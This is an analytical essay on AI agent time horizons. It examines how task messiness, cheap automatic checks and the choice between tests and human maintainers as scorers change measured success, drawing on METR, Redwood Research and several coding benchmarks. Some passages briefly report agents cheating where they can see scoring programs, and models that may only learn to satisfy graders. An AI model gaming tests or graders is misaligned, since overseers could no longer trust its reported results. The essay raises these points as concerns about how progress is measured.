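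This form also lets us express messiness as task length. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55, so one point of messiness lowers the odds about as much as making the task 45% longer. The four points between the two invoice projects would lower them as much as making the task 4.5 times as long, so agents' time horizon would be 4.5 times shorter on the vague version. This assumes that the points for missing feedback lower the odds as much as the average point does. Kwa and colleagues' results can't confirm this, because they analysed only the total, in which a missing check counts as much as a changing environment.

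The slope could be wrong in either direction. Kwa and colleagues say they chose the properties partly because they expected them to be difficult for the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness. They also expected adjustments based on messiness to work less well for models released much earlier or later.

Correcting for length before measuring messiness has the opposite effect. Messier tasks tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores, so the curve that predicts success from length already includes some of the drop in success due to messiness. If messiness and the logarithm of length had a correlation of 0.5, for example, a true drop of 10.8 percentage points would be measured as 8.1.

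The estimated effect of messiness also depends on how difficulty rises with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while difficulty rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. One likely reason is that people spend much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions and working out how to submit. METR watched recordings and found that this took between 25% and 75% of the time on many 5- to 15-minute tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily, so two-minute tasks look harder than predicted, half-hour tasks easier, and the longest tasks harder again. Because messiness increases with length, the error among short tasks would hide part of the apparent effect of messiness on success,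 while the error among long tasks would exaggerate it.

More data would help with all of this, but the task suite is small. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the types of task that happen to be common at a given length, including messy ones, strongly influence the results. The resulting uncertainty in a model's time horizon is often a factor of two in either direction.

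### Progress on the tidy and messy halves

Lifland worried that agents might be improving mainly by trying things and keeping what works. If so, success should have risen faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones. Kwa and colleagues checked this by splitting the tasks into a tidier and a messier half, and each half into tasks under and over an hour. On the tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no plateau in the messier half and no sign that it was improving much more slowly than the tidier half.

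This is the best evidence from the period that the gap was not growing, and whether the gap is growing matters more to a long-range forecast than its size. But equal rises in percentage points don't always mean equal progress. Suppose the tidy half had gone from 50% to 90% and the messy half from 20% to 60%. The odds of success would have grown ninefold on the tidy tasks and sixfold on the messy ones. METR's formula converts these to 3.7 and 3.0 doublings of the time horizon, so the messy half would have progressed more slowly even though the two lines on the chart stayed parallel.

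The messier half of the tasks was also scored automatically, so a model that had only learned to satisfy scoring programs could have improved on both halves. Someone has to examine the work itself to detect this, as METR later did by asking experts to judge it.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin draws a much harsher conclusion from the same split. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he argues that this should have been METR's headline result because Kwa and colleagues chose the 16 properties to capture how real work differs from their tasks.

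He is right that the messier half is closer to real work, and a reader who knows only the headline time horizons would probably overestimate what agents could do in early 2025. But the 30% is an average over tasks of very different lengths, so it reflects length as well as messiness. On Jurkovic's reading of METR's charts, the best success rate on messy tasks was about 60% for those under an hour and about 10% for longer ones.

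Witkin identified 35 of the HCAST task families that METR used and found that 11 consist of tasks with public solutions, which models may have seen in training. If most of those tasks are in the less messy half, memorised answers would make messiness appear to reduce success more than it does. Nobody has reported how many of these tasks are in each half.

### Jurkovic's lag

A lag is the number of months between the best models reaching a given success rate on tidy tasks and reaching the same rate on messy ones. Jurkovic read two lags from METR's charts for the forecast with Lifland.

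| Task length | Best success on messy tasks | When models passed that level on tidy tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | About 60%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | November 2023, GPT-4 1106 | 15 months |
| Over 1 hour | About 10%, o1, December 2024 | May 2024, GPT-4o | 7 months |

The method is attractive because it requires only a chart and gives an answer in months without assuming anything about odds or doubling times.

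The 7-month lag is much weaker evidence than the other lag because it is based on success rates near 10%. If 20 of the long tasks were messy (METR gives no count), a 10% rate would mean two solved tasks, and solving one more would raise it to 15%. Low rates also make lags look short, because when agents fail at nearly all tasks over an hour, their success rates on the messy and tidy halves can't differ much.

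Success on long tasks was also about to rise quickly. RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours of work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human standard on them in 4% of its attempts, and o3, released two months later, did so in 40%. The same chart could have given quite a different lag that summer. The data on long tasks were therefore too thin to give much support to Jurkovic's choice of 7 months over 15, which rested on the resemblance between long tasks and the feedback milestone.

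The 15-month lag is based on better data, but task length accounts for some of it. Tasks under an hour range from one minute to 60, and the messier ones are probably longer on average. If they took people twice as long as the tidy ones, that difference alone would explain about 7 of the 15 months, because the time horizon takes about 7 months to double at the long-run rate.

Release dates also make the lag uncertain. The only earlier model in the comparison was the GPT-4 of March 2023, so models could have become good enough to pass 60% on tidy tasks at any time in the eight months before GPT-4 1106 came out. The lag in underlying ability could therefore be as long as 23 months.

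Fifteen months is 2.2 doublings at the long-run rate, about the same as the four-point difference between the two invoice projects. This agreement is weak evidence, because both calculations use the same tasks and ratings, and neither separates missing feedback from other kinds of messiness. A lag between halves also depends on where the tasks are split. The highest score in METR's messier half is 8 points, and a month-long project from a vague request could easily score higher.

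### Scrambled files and hidden functions

METR also made one task messier, which allowed it to compare two versions of the same task instead of different tasks. The original version gave the agent a set of nested folders and asked, "According to the AR report, how many tasks did the best-performing agent complete?" The answer, four, was somewhere in the files. In the messier version, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names such as "final", and told the agent only that one of the files contained the answer.

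People took 53 minutes on the messier version and 24 minutes on the original. By METR's formula, this 2.2-fold increase should have lowered o1's success rate from 34% to about 21%, but the rate rose to 50%.

This happened because the tidy instructions mistakenly called the "ARA report" the "AR report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through the files more broadly and found the right one more often. METR ran about a hundred attempts in total. If these were split evenly, chance could explain the rise from 34% to 50%, but it is unlikely to explain why success didn't fall as predicted.

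The test shows that how messy a task seems to people can be a poor guide to what makes it hard for an agent. It provides less evidence about feedback, because METR changed how hard the information was to find but not the agent's ability to check its answer. Neither version gave any confirmation that an answer was right. The test also covered only one task and, for agents, one model. An equivalent test for feedback would keep the same files and question, and add or remove a program that accepts or rejects an answer.

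Two other tasks, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", come closer to showing the effect of scarce feedback. Both involve a hidden function with costly probes, and both were unusually hard for models given the tasks' length. Kwa and colleagues link this to a wider pattern in which every model they tested often had trouble verifying its solution without tests or another easy check.

Agents tend to guess before they look for information, a habit that usually does no harm but hurts them when probes are limited. In one task, the instructions told agents that a local file documented the programming interface they had to use. They typically began by guessing at the interface and opened the file only after an error. In another task, agents had to read a file with an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that would have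 identified it. Guessing works when a wrong guess does no harm and produces an error message. To identify a hidden function with few probes, an agent has to think of several functions that fit what it has seen and choose the probe that best distinguishes them.

METR's sample of failed runs suggests that the newer models of the period had become better at using feedback without necessarily becoming better at looking for it. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 but only 2 of 32 by o1, so o1 was much better at responding to errors that the environment reported. However, 16 of o1's failures came from giving up early, which includes submitting work without checking it, compared with 8 of GPT-4's. The comparison is imperfect because o1 failed at harder tasks.

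We can't tell from either hidden-function task how much of the difficulty came from the price of the probes, because working out an unknown function may be hard for language models even when probes are free. METR could have tested this by running the same tasks with free probes, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### Ratings of newer models

No one appears to have repeated METR's analysis with the same 16 properties on the models of 2026. The closest attempt is *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post that looks for what makes some tasks unexpectedly easy for AI. For the post, GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task and rated it on about 25 properties, nearly all yes-or-no. Many of these describe feedback much more precisely than METR's properties did. Separate ratings record whether the agent can run the exact scoring program, whether it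 can build a reasonable substitute, whether it can tell a pass from a fail before submitting, and whether it gets useful detail such as error messages.

The author then compared these ratings with how much better or worse four models did than task length predicted. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Before running the full analysis, the author named the three properties that seemed most promising. One was that a task is easy to check and needs no new ideas. Another was that an agent can make steady progress by combining known methods, or that the task is too simple to need this. All three effects were small, and one was the opposite of what was expected. In a wider set of properties, only whether known approaches suffice had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures.

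Newer models may cope better with missing checks on tasks of this size. That would fit Kwa and colleagues' warning that their task properties suited the models of 2023 to 2025. But the null result is weak evidence for this explanation, because the confidence intervals were wide, the author checked only some of GPT-5.4's ratings, and METR's suite had become too easy for the best models. Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that the data had never been sufficient for some subset analyses and that the suite lacked longer tasks.

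Cheating could also hide an effect of feedback on success. An agent caught cheating scores zero, even on a task it could have solved honestly. Agents probably have the most opportunity to cheat where they can see the scoring program, which is also where feedback is best. The zeros would then lower success on the tasks that good feedback should make easier.

The author still believes that AI is much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and suspects that the main causes are familiarity from training and the chance to improve a solution step by step. METR's suite is poorly suited to testing this because a program can grade every task in it. Kwa observed that any task a program can grade can also be used to train models, and that AI companies do this extensively. An agent that gets no score while working on a METR task may still have practised on thousands of similar tasks that were scored.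 A rating of what the agent can check during the task would miss that earlier feedback.

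## Comparing task types: long projects that come with a cheap check

METR's suite has hardly any projects that last for weeks, so it offers little evidence about them. By 2026 agents were finishing some projects of that length, mostly ones whose results a program could easily check. Forecasters could therefore compare whole classes of work instead of single tasks. The horizon ratio is the time horizon on one class of tasks divided by the time horizon on another. If two classes differed only in how much feedback the agent gets, the ratio would measure how much that difference in feedback affects the time horizon.

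### A ratio of about twenty

Ryan Greenblatt estimated two such ratios in April 2026, in the Redwood Research essay on massive software tasks. The first concerns easy-to-check tasks, whose results an agent can test cheaply and automatically any number of times, and particularly those that need few new ideas. He estimated the 50% time horizon of public models on such tasks, as of 1 March, at between a month and several years, assuming that the agents can spend about as much as a human would cost. By his estimate, this is about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and he thinks a ratio well above 100 is plausible. He had expected a ratio of about 4, and the difference was one reason he shortened his AI timelines. On tasks drawn at random from the internal work of AI companies, he thinks the horizon is 2 to 3 times shorter than on METR's suite. Multiplying the two ratios, the horizon on easy-to-check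 tasks would be 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary company work.

These numbers are most consistent at the low end. A working month is about 167 hours, and a twentieth of that is a little over 8 hours. That is a believable horizon on METR's suite for the best models of March 2026, since METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours. From the same 8-hour base, a horizon of three working years would require a ratio of about 700.

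Greenblatt's figures are judgements based on his own trials, a C compiler that Claude had written, early results from METR and Epoch AI, and some results on finding and exploiting security flaws. They agree with the ranking of tasks in the same essay. A developer can score METR's tasks, but the agent mostly can't check them as it works, and much of the work inside AI companies is hard for anyone to check. The horizon is 20 times shorter when the agent can't check its own work, and only another 2 to 3 times shorter when the developer can't easily check it either. Greenblatt's explanation is that the company can use an easy check in training to reward correct work, and the agent can use it on the job to find out what is still wrong.

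Greenblatt attributes most of the factor of 20 to the mix of tasks, which differs in more than checkability, so the whole factor should not be treated as the effect of feedback. Small, steady improvements get an agent further on the easy-to-check projects, and the METR tasks that agents still fail are not typical software engineering. He thinks a better set-up for METR's agents, one that pushed them to write tests and then work until the tests passed, might make a moderately big difference but would not explain most of the ratio. He doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes. If feedback accounted for half of the ratio on a logarithmic scale, for example, it would be worth a factor of about 4.5.

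### Greenblatt's own trials

Two of the trials were software projects that Greenblatt thinks would each take 3 to 30 years of human work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on, and reused much of it for other tasks. The agents then worked inside an orchestrator, a program he had written to split a job into pieces and assign them to AI agents. He stepped in to remind them which metrics mattered most, to keep them working when they treated the job as finished, and to make them clean up their code.

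The 3 to 12 months of work that Greenblatt credits to the agents was uneven, and the code quality was low. In one project, their program beat or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects but fell short in others, and it had bugs and missing features. The other project seemed likely to produce an impressive program, though one mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

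This doesn't establish a horizon of 3 to 12 months, because METR's measure counts only tasks that an agent finishes. An agent that does one year's work on a ten-year project has failed the ten-year task. It might also have failed a self-contained one-year project, since the last part of a job, when only obscure bugs remain, is often the hardest. People can also disagree about how many months of useful work an agent has done when much of its code will need rewriting.

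In the AI research task, agents made only days of progress, even though their results were just as easy to check. They spent most of their time adjusting details, waited a long time for experiments to finish, and were poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones were worth pursuing. A score shows whether a change helped but not which change to try next, and few obvious changes are left in a program that experts have already optimised.

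Greenblatt originally built the orchestrator to automate small AI safety research projects. On those, it could do fairly straightforward pieces of work that would take a person from a day to a few weeks. The main obstacle was that agents made poor choices or mistook bad results for good ones. This is the closest the essay comes to a controlled comparison, because the set-up is the same but the work is harder to check. However, the projects were too small for any agent to have done a year's work on one.

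### Programs rebuilt from the outside

*MirrorCode*, the program-rebuilding benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, is better documented. According to Epoch AI, agents have the original program, its documentation, and a tool that scores their code on the visible tests without ending the attempt, but no internet access. People chose the 25 programs, assembled hundreds to thousands of tests for each, and built the sandbox. No one helped the agents during the runs, even in one that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

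Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run passed every test, and for four more the best run passed over 99%. Rebuilding gotree, the bioinformatics toolkit, cost between $100 and $400. Agents struggled most with ruff, a program that checks and reformats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email.

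A count of programs with at least one perfect run pools different models, languages and repeated attempts, so it is a form of best-of-K in which the hidden tests are used to select the best run. The rate for a single model is lower. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also reports that every model failed on all of the largest programs, but the researchers, as Clark quotes them, say that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The two accounts may use different standards of success. Epoch AI counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, but describes the rebuilt gotree as near-perfect because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001.

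Memorization could have helped the agents, since the original programs are open source and their code was probably in the training data. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they did seem to have memorized. Memorization therefore can't explain most of the results, although it may have raised the scores.

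The human times are a bigger problem for estimating a horizon ratio. Epoch AI estimates that gotree would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. *WeirdML Time Horizons* shows how far off such estimates can be. Its author had no human times for a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, so he or she used predictions from four language models, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 38 hours. The author's own predictions for three of the tasks, made before seeing the models' predictions, were 3 to 8 times shorter. Adjusting all the times to match lowered the horizons to about the level of METR's. If Greenblatt's human times were too long by the same factor, his ratio of 20 would be between 2.5 and 7.

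*MirrorCode* also differs from METR's suite in more than task length. A member of METR's staff, replying to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, wrote that the new tasks had turned out to be less representative of those already in the suite. Models also seem to have partly mastered the new tasks while the benchmark was still in development. So the difference between the two sets of results reflects both the value of feedback and the choice of tasks.

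### A compiler and a migration

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a computer can run, are well suited to this kind of work. Anyone can compile a program with both the new compiler and an established one, run the two versions and compare what they do. Greenblatt cites a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely without human help.

A commenter on the Redwood Research essay thought this example much weaker than it sounds. The commenter links to a comparison with the standard compiler GCC and says that Claude's compiler covers only the easier parts of the job, copies the hard parts of those from existing work, and is over 100,000 times slower than a real compiler. Even if the last figure comes from an extreme case, the criticism identifies a real limit of checks that are easy to run. A program can get full marks on a test that compares outputs even if it produces the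 right answer far too slowly. Speed is easy to measure, so the people who set up a project can add it to the score if they think of it.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports that by 2026 the best models could migrate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, to the Rust programming language in a week. A migration is easier to specify than a rebuild without the source code, because the agent can read the old code as well as run it, and every existing test of the program's behaviour still applies. The speed doesn't show how much of the planning and correction engineers did that week, so the case is better evidence that feedback makes large jobs fast than that agents can do them alone.

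The same work warns against treating a task's checkability as fixed, because a task may look impossible to verify partly due to current models' weaknesses. If so, some tasks will become easy to check as models improve, and a ratio from early 2026 will describe only the models of that time.

### Why a check lengthens a project

A simple model shows how a cheap check could have such a large effect. Suppose an agent works in steps, and each step has a probability e of introducing an error that would ruin the project. The agent catches and repairs a share q of these errors in time. Each step then leaves behind a fatal error with probability e(1 − q), and the chance of completing n steps without one is

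(1 − e(1 − q))ⁿ ≈ exp(−e(1 − q)n)

Setting this to one half gives the number of steps that half of all runs survive:

n = ln 2 / (e(1 − q))

With an error rate of 1% per step, the formula gives these lengths:

| Share of errors repaired | Steps that half of runs survive | Ratio to no repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 1 |
| 50% | 139 | 2 |
| 75% | 277 | 4 |
| 90% | 693 | 10 |
| 95% | 1,386 | 20 |
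| 99% | 6,931 | 100 |

The ratio is 1/(1 − q), whatever the error rate. Greenblatt had expected a ratio that corresponds to agents repairing three errors in four with a check, and found one that corresponds to 19 in 20. Real agents also repair some errors without outside help, which this formula ignores, so the ratio depends on the share of errors left unrepaired with and without the check. An agent that repairs 60% of its errors unaided and 98% with a test suite leaves 40% unrepaired in the first case and 2% in the second, so the ratio is again 20.

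Repairs add little work in this model. If each one takes ten extra steps, an agent with a 1% error rate that repairs 95% of its errors does less than 10% more work. An error that would end a project without tests adds only a few steps when tests catch it. Greenblatt similarly says that the agents in his software trials often set bad priorities, but that this was rarely disastrous because they kept iterating.

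The model also explains why he expects the horizon on these tasks to grow faster than exponentially. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, and raising it from 95% to 97.5%, half as large an improvement, doubles it again. An agent that could notice and repair every mistake could complete projects of any length. But the remaining errors may be the hardest to find, in which case each halving of the unrepaired errors could take as long as the one before, or longer.

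Errors that the check cannot detect set a stricter limit. If a test suite can catch only half of the fatal errors, even an agent that fixes every error caught can at most double its horizon. Tests that an agent wrote itself for the one-sentence invoice request would have this weakness.

On a benchmark, by contrast, the tests usually define success, so errors they miss don't count. *MirrorCode* reduces this problem by hiding some of its tests, but the hidden tests come from the same sources as the visible ones. Some of the ratio of 20 may therefore come from defining success more leniently on easy-to-check projects, and an expert who had to maintain the code might find a smaller difference.

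### Do errors come at a constant rate?

The formula assumes that every step on every task carries the same risk. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of this kind in 2025. In his model, an agent's success rate has a half-life, meaning that its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount.

If the risk is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 2 / ln 1.25, or about 3.1, times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, a constant risk gives a 6% chance of completing an eight-hour task, while METR's formula, with the slope used earlier, gives 23%. These figures suggest that agents complete long tasks more often than a constant risk implies. The comparison is not decisive, because METR's figures come from a fitted curve whose shape Kwa and colleagues also had to assume.

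Repeated attempts at the same task are better evidence of why agents fail. If luck alone decided success, an agent would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on nearly every task near its horizon. GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of METR's tasks of that length, and it always failed on another third. Similarly, Greenblatt says the 50% horizon in general mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, not how often it slips. A check helps an agent recover from slips but doesn't give it abilities it lacks.

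We can add this to the model by supposing that a third of tasks are beyond the agent, however short they are. To succeed on half of all tasks, it then has to complete three-quarters of the others. With an error rate of 1%, it can do this for tasks of up to 29 steps without repairs, and up to 575 steps if it repairs 95% of errors. Repair still multiplies the maximum length by 20, but it cannot raise the agent's overall success rate to 80%, because a third of the tasks remain beyond the agent.

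This may be why Greenblatt expected AI systems at the end of 2026 to have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easy-to-check tasks that need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days. The difference matters for the AI 2027 forecast, whose milestones require an 80% success rate. Agents with a 50% horizon of a year on well-tested projects might not have reached even the milestone before the feedback gap.

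### When the check is exact

In mathematics, a proof assistant misses far fewer errors than a test suite does in software. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. It rejects a proof with a gap and identifies the step that fails, and an agent can run it as often as time and compute allow. Because it checks the whole argument, while a test suite only samples a program's behaviour, an accepted proof has no undiscovered logical error unless the assistant itself is faulty. In the model above, the agent can find and repair almost every logical error, so the length of a proof should be a much smaller obstacle than the length of a software project.

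People still have to decide what to prove and check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This resembles the problem of a vague request, but it is usually smaller because a theorem is short and its definitions are public. The proof assistant also can't check whether a valid step helps prove the theorem. An agent may prove a hundred correct lemmas and be no closer to finishing, the same difficulty that held back the agents in Greenblatt's AI research task. So success in formal mathematics shows how far agents can go when nearly all their errors are visible, but it is weaker evidence about work in which somebody has to judge whether the result is what was wanted.

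### Long projects or many short ones?

The most serious objection to the ratio of 20 is that the projects behind it may not be long in the relevant sense. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research essay proposed a different measure of length. Suppose a company could hire as many people as it liked, but each could work on the project for only T hours. By this measure, the project's horizon is the smallest T at which they could still finish it.

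The commenter thinks T could be a few days for rebuilding a program. Each newcomer could pick one failing test, run the original program to see what it should do, write the missing code, and use the other tests to check that nothing else had broken. The resulting code would be hard to maintain and would have many mistakes in the parts the tests didn't cover, which is roughly how the commenter describes the programs that AI agents rebuild. Searching for security flaws is also easy to divide, because different people can look in different places. On this view, the agents' true horizon on such tasks is quite possibly a few days or a week, not months or a year.

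METR's definition supports part of this, since it does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. The way agents work on *MirrorCode* supports it too. A long run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the software repeatedly condenses the history and the model continues from the shortened version, much like a newcomer taking over the project with a page of notes.

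If the commenter is right, the ratio is much smaller. A few days to a week is about 24 to 40 working hours, and METR's horizon for the best models in early 2026 was perhaps 5 to 10 hours, which gives a ratio between 2.4 and 8. This range includes the ratio of 4 that Greenblatt originally expected.

Greenblatt broadly agreed. He thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be a few days by this measure, and said that his orchestrator mostly just splits up tasks. But he pointed out that his estimate caps agents' spending at between 1% and 100% of what a human would cost, depending on the task. The gotree result suggests that splitting up tasks need not be wasteful. At $100 an hour, an engineer would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, while the agent cost $251, or between 0.4% and 3% of that.

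He also argued that a short horizon by the new measure could matter more than the same horizon by the old one. To make the measure precise, he suggested comparing the AI to a team whose members each leave after a week, and who together may use up to about 100 times the labour the job would normally need. An AI that could match such a team half of the time might speed up AI research a great deal, and would be much more important than one with an ordinary one-week horizon. AI agents may also become better than people at working in relays, because they can take in a lot of written material quickly. The commenter accepted that the effects could be large, but expected performance to be less impressive on work that is hard to hand over.

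Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's blog, was more optimistic about the same idea, arguing that once agents can reliably do eight-hour tasks, a coordinating program should be able to cut most well-specified projects into eight-hour pieces, and the horizon on such projects would then rise sharply. This argument depends heavily on the project being well specified. When a test suite defines the job, a newcomer can see whether a piece is finished without knowing anything about the rest. With a vague request, each newcomer would need to understand what the client wants and why earlier workers made their choices, and much of that understanding would be lost at every handover. Being easy to check is therefore part of what makes a project easy to split, so the commenter's explanation overlaps with Greenblatt's.

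The failures on *MirrorCode* don't distinguish between them. Greenblatt expects software that depends heavily on algorithms to be hard to build in small steps, and the mathematics package fits this. But ruff, the program agents struggled with most, applies a long list of largely separate rules, so it should have been easy to divide up.

A cleaner comparison keeps the tasks the same and changes only the feedback, so that the tasks are equally easy to split in both conditions. *NL2Repo-Bench* comes close to this, although its libraries are much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 3 of 104 libraries when the tests were hidden and 18 when it could see them, which multiplies the odds of success by about 7. METR's formula, with the slope from earlier, converts this to a horizon ratio of 7^(1/0.86), or nearly 10. That ratio is rough, since two more completions with hidden tests would have lowered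 it to about 5 and two fewer would have raised it to about 35. Some of the gain also came from reading the tests as a fuller specification. Even so, the result suggests that a large part of Greenblatt's ratio could remain after accounting for how easily the tasks split.

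## Comparing scorers: the same work judged by tests and by people

In all of these comparisons, a program decided whether the agent had succeeded. In the vague-request milestone, people decide, so forecasters also need to know how often work that passes tests would satisfy a person. Researchers can measure this by grading the same work twice. After an agent finishes a change to a software project, researchers run a test suite on it. An expert then judges whether the project could use the change as it stands, which is called holistic scoring. The task, the agent and the feedback it had while working are the same in both gradings, so any difference in the results comes from the scorers.

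### How current models do

For the models of late 2026, the best evidence on the second kind of grade is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote down what a solution needs before they would merge it into the project. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Six other models scored between 17.7% and 28.6%.

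A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and one that meets them all can still lose points for lesser faults, so these scores differ from the share of solutions that a maintainer would merge. Since no solution can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met every blocking criterion, and the true share may be much higher.

No maintainer looks at the finished work either. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that programs apply the criteria. Some run tests or check which files the agent changed, and a language model reviews code quality against the maintainer's written instructions. In the previous version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents work alone and cannot see the tests. The benchmark therefore shows how often agents meet maintainers' standards without feedback from the scorer, but not how many of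 the failures would have passed ordinary tests.

Lu and colleagues describe a task in which working code failed a blocking criterion. The task was to write a new function for printing warnings and use it everywhere the program printed one. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The program printed the right text, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. One sentence of feedback from a reviewer would probably have been enough to get this fixed.

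The result also depends on how strict the maintainers are. On version 1.1, the same eight models all scored between 43.9% and 54.6%. For version 2.0, Cognition added 43% more blocking criteria and chose tasks whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. Opus 5.5 scored 9 points lower and Kimi K3 scored 26 points lower. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found cases the original had missed. Some of the human work that projects accepted might therefore fail too. A score for human developers would make 45.5% much easier to interpret.

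### Working code that nobody could merge

METR (2025) graded the same work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet using both tests and human reviewers. The model had a time horizon of about an hour, yet experienced open-source developers had worked more slowly in a METR trial when they used AI tools from the same period, and METR wanted to explain the discrepancy. It gave the model 18 issues from that trial, 15 from a large JavaScript library and three from a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The model couldn't see the tests those developers had written.

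The AI system passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then examined one attempt at each of 15 issues and found that the project could not have merged any of them without changes, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Among the 4 that passed the tests | Among the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Important parts have no adequate tests | 4 | 10 |
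| Documentation is missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems, such as long-winded or fragile code | 2 | 7 |

Apart from the first row, the faults were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed. In one typical case, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. Its function passed all 26 tests and behaved the same as the human version. But it repeated what an existing library function already did, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes.

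The four changes that passed needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, a third of the 1.3 hours a developer took on average to do the whole job, so the agent saved some work even though it finished none of the tasks. These times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

The result is also compatible with a fairly high success rate. If half of all test-passing changes were fit to merge, about one in 16 samples of four would contain no mergeable changes. Both projects are large and mature, with strict rules about documentation and tests, so a small company might have accepted some of the same code.

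### What maintainers rejected

A larger study reduced several of these problems. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three open-source projects that supply tasks to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software issues with tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes for 95 issues, written by five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they treated human work.

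METR adjusted the maintainers' scores by mixing 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged in with the models' changes, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. With this adjustment, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it.

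A rejected change could still be nearly right. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the 32% they rejected had only small problems. To check whether this was also true of the agents' changes, METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, a threshold that about 85% of the human changes met. The agents' adjusted scores were still only about half as high as under the tests, so minor objections can't explain most of the difference.

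The maintainers rejected AI changes mainly because the code didn't solve the problem, broke something else, or was of low quality. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but more of its passing changes failed to do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 turned many outright failures into changes whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

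Both kinds of scorer make mistakes. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change can reject a valid solution that works differently. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one issue. Maintainers can miss things too. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that only about one in nine of the agents' performance fixes included a performance test, and it found no sign that including tests made a fix more likely to be merged.

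METR also converted both sets of grades into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers, a horizon ratio of about 6. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 2 to about 20. The estimates are imprecise because most tasks are of similar length and their human completion times are given only in broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour.

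The maintainers' general strictness also seems to lower the 8-minute figure. This is the task length at which they would accept half of the agent's changes, but they accept only 68% of human ones. If the threshold were instead 34%, half the human rate, METR's formula with the slope used earlier would give a horizon of about 17 minutes and a ratio of about 3.

The data are weak evidence that the difference between the scorers grew with newer models, and no evidence that it shrank. The success rate under the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the rate under the maintainers (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, this fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects the maintainers' scores rose faster.

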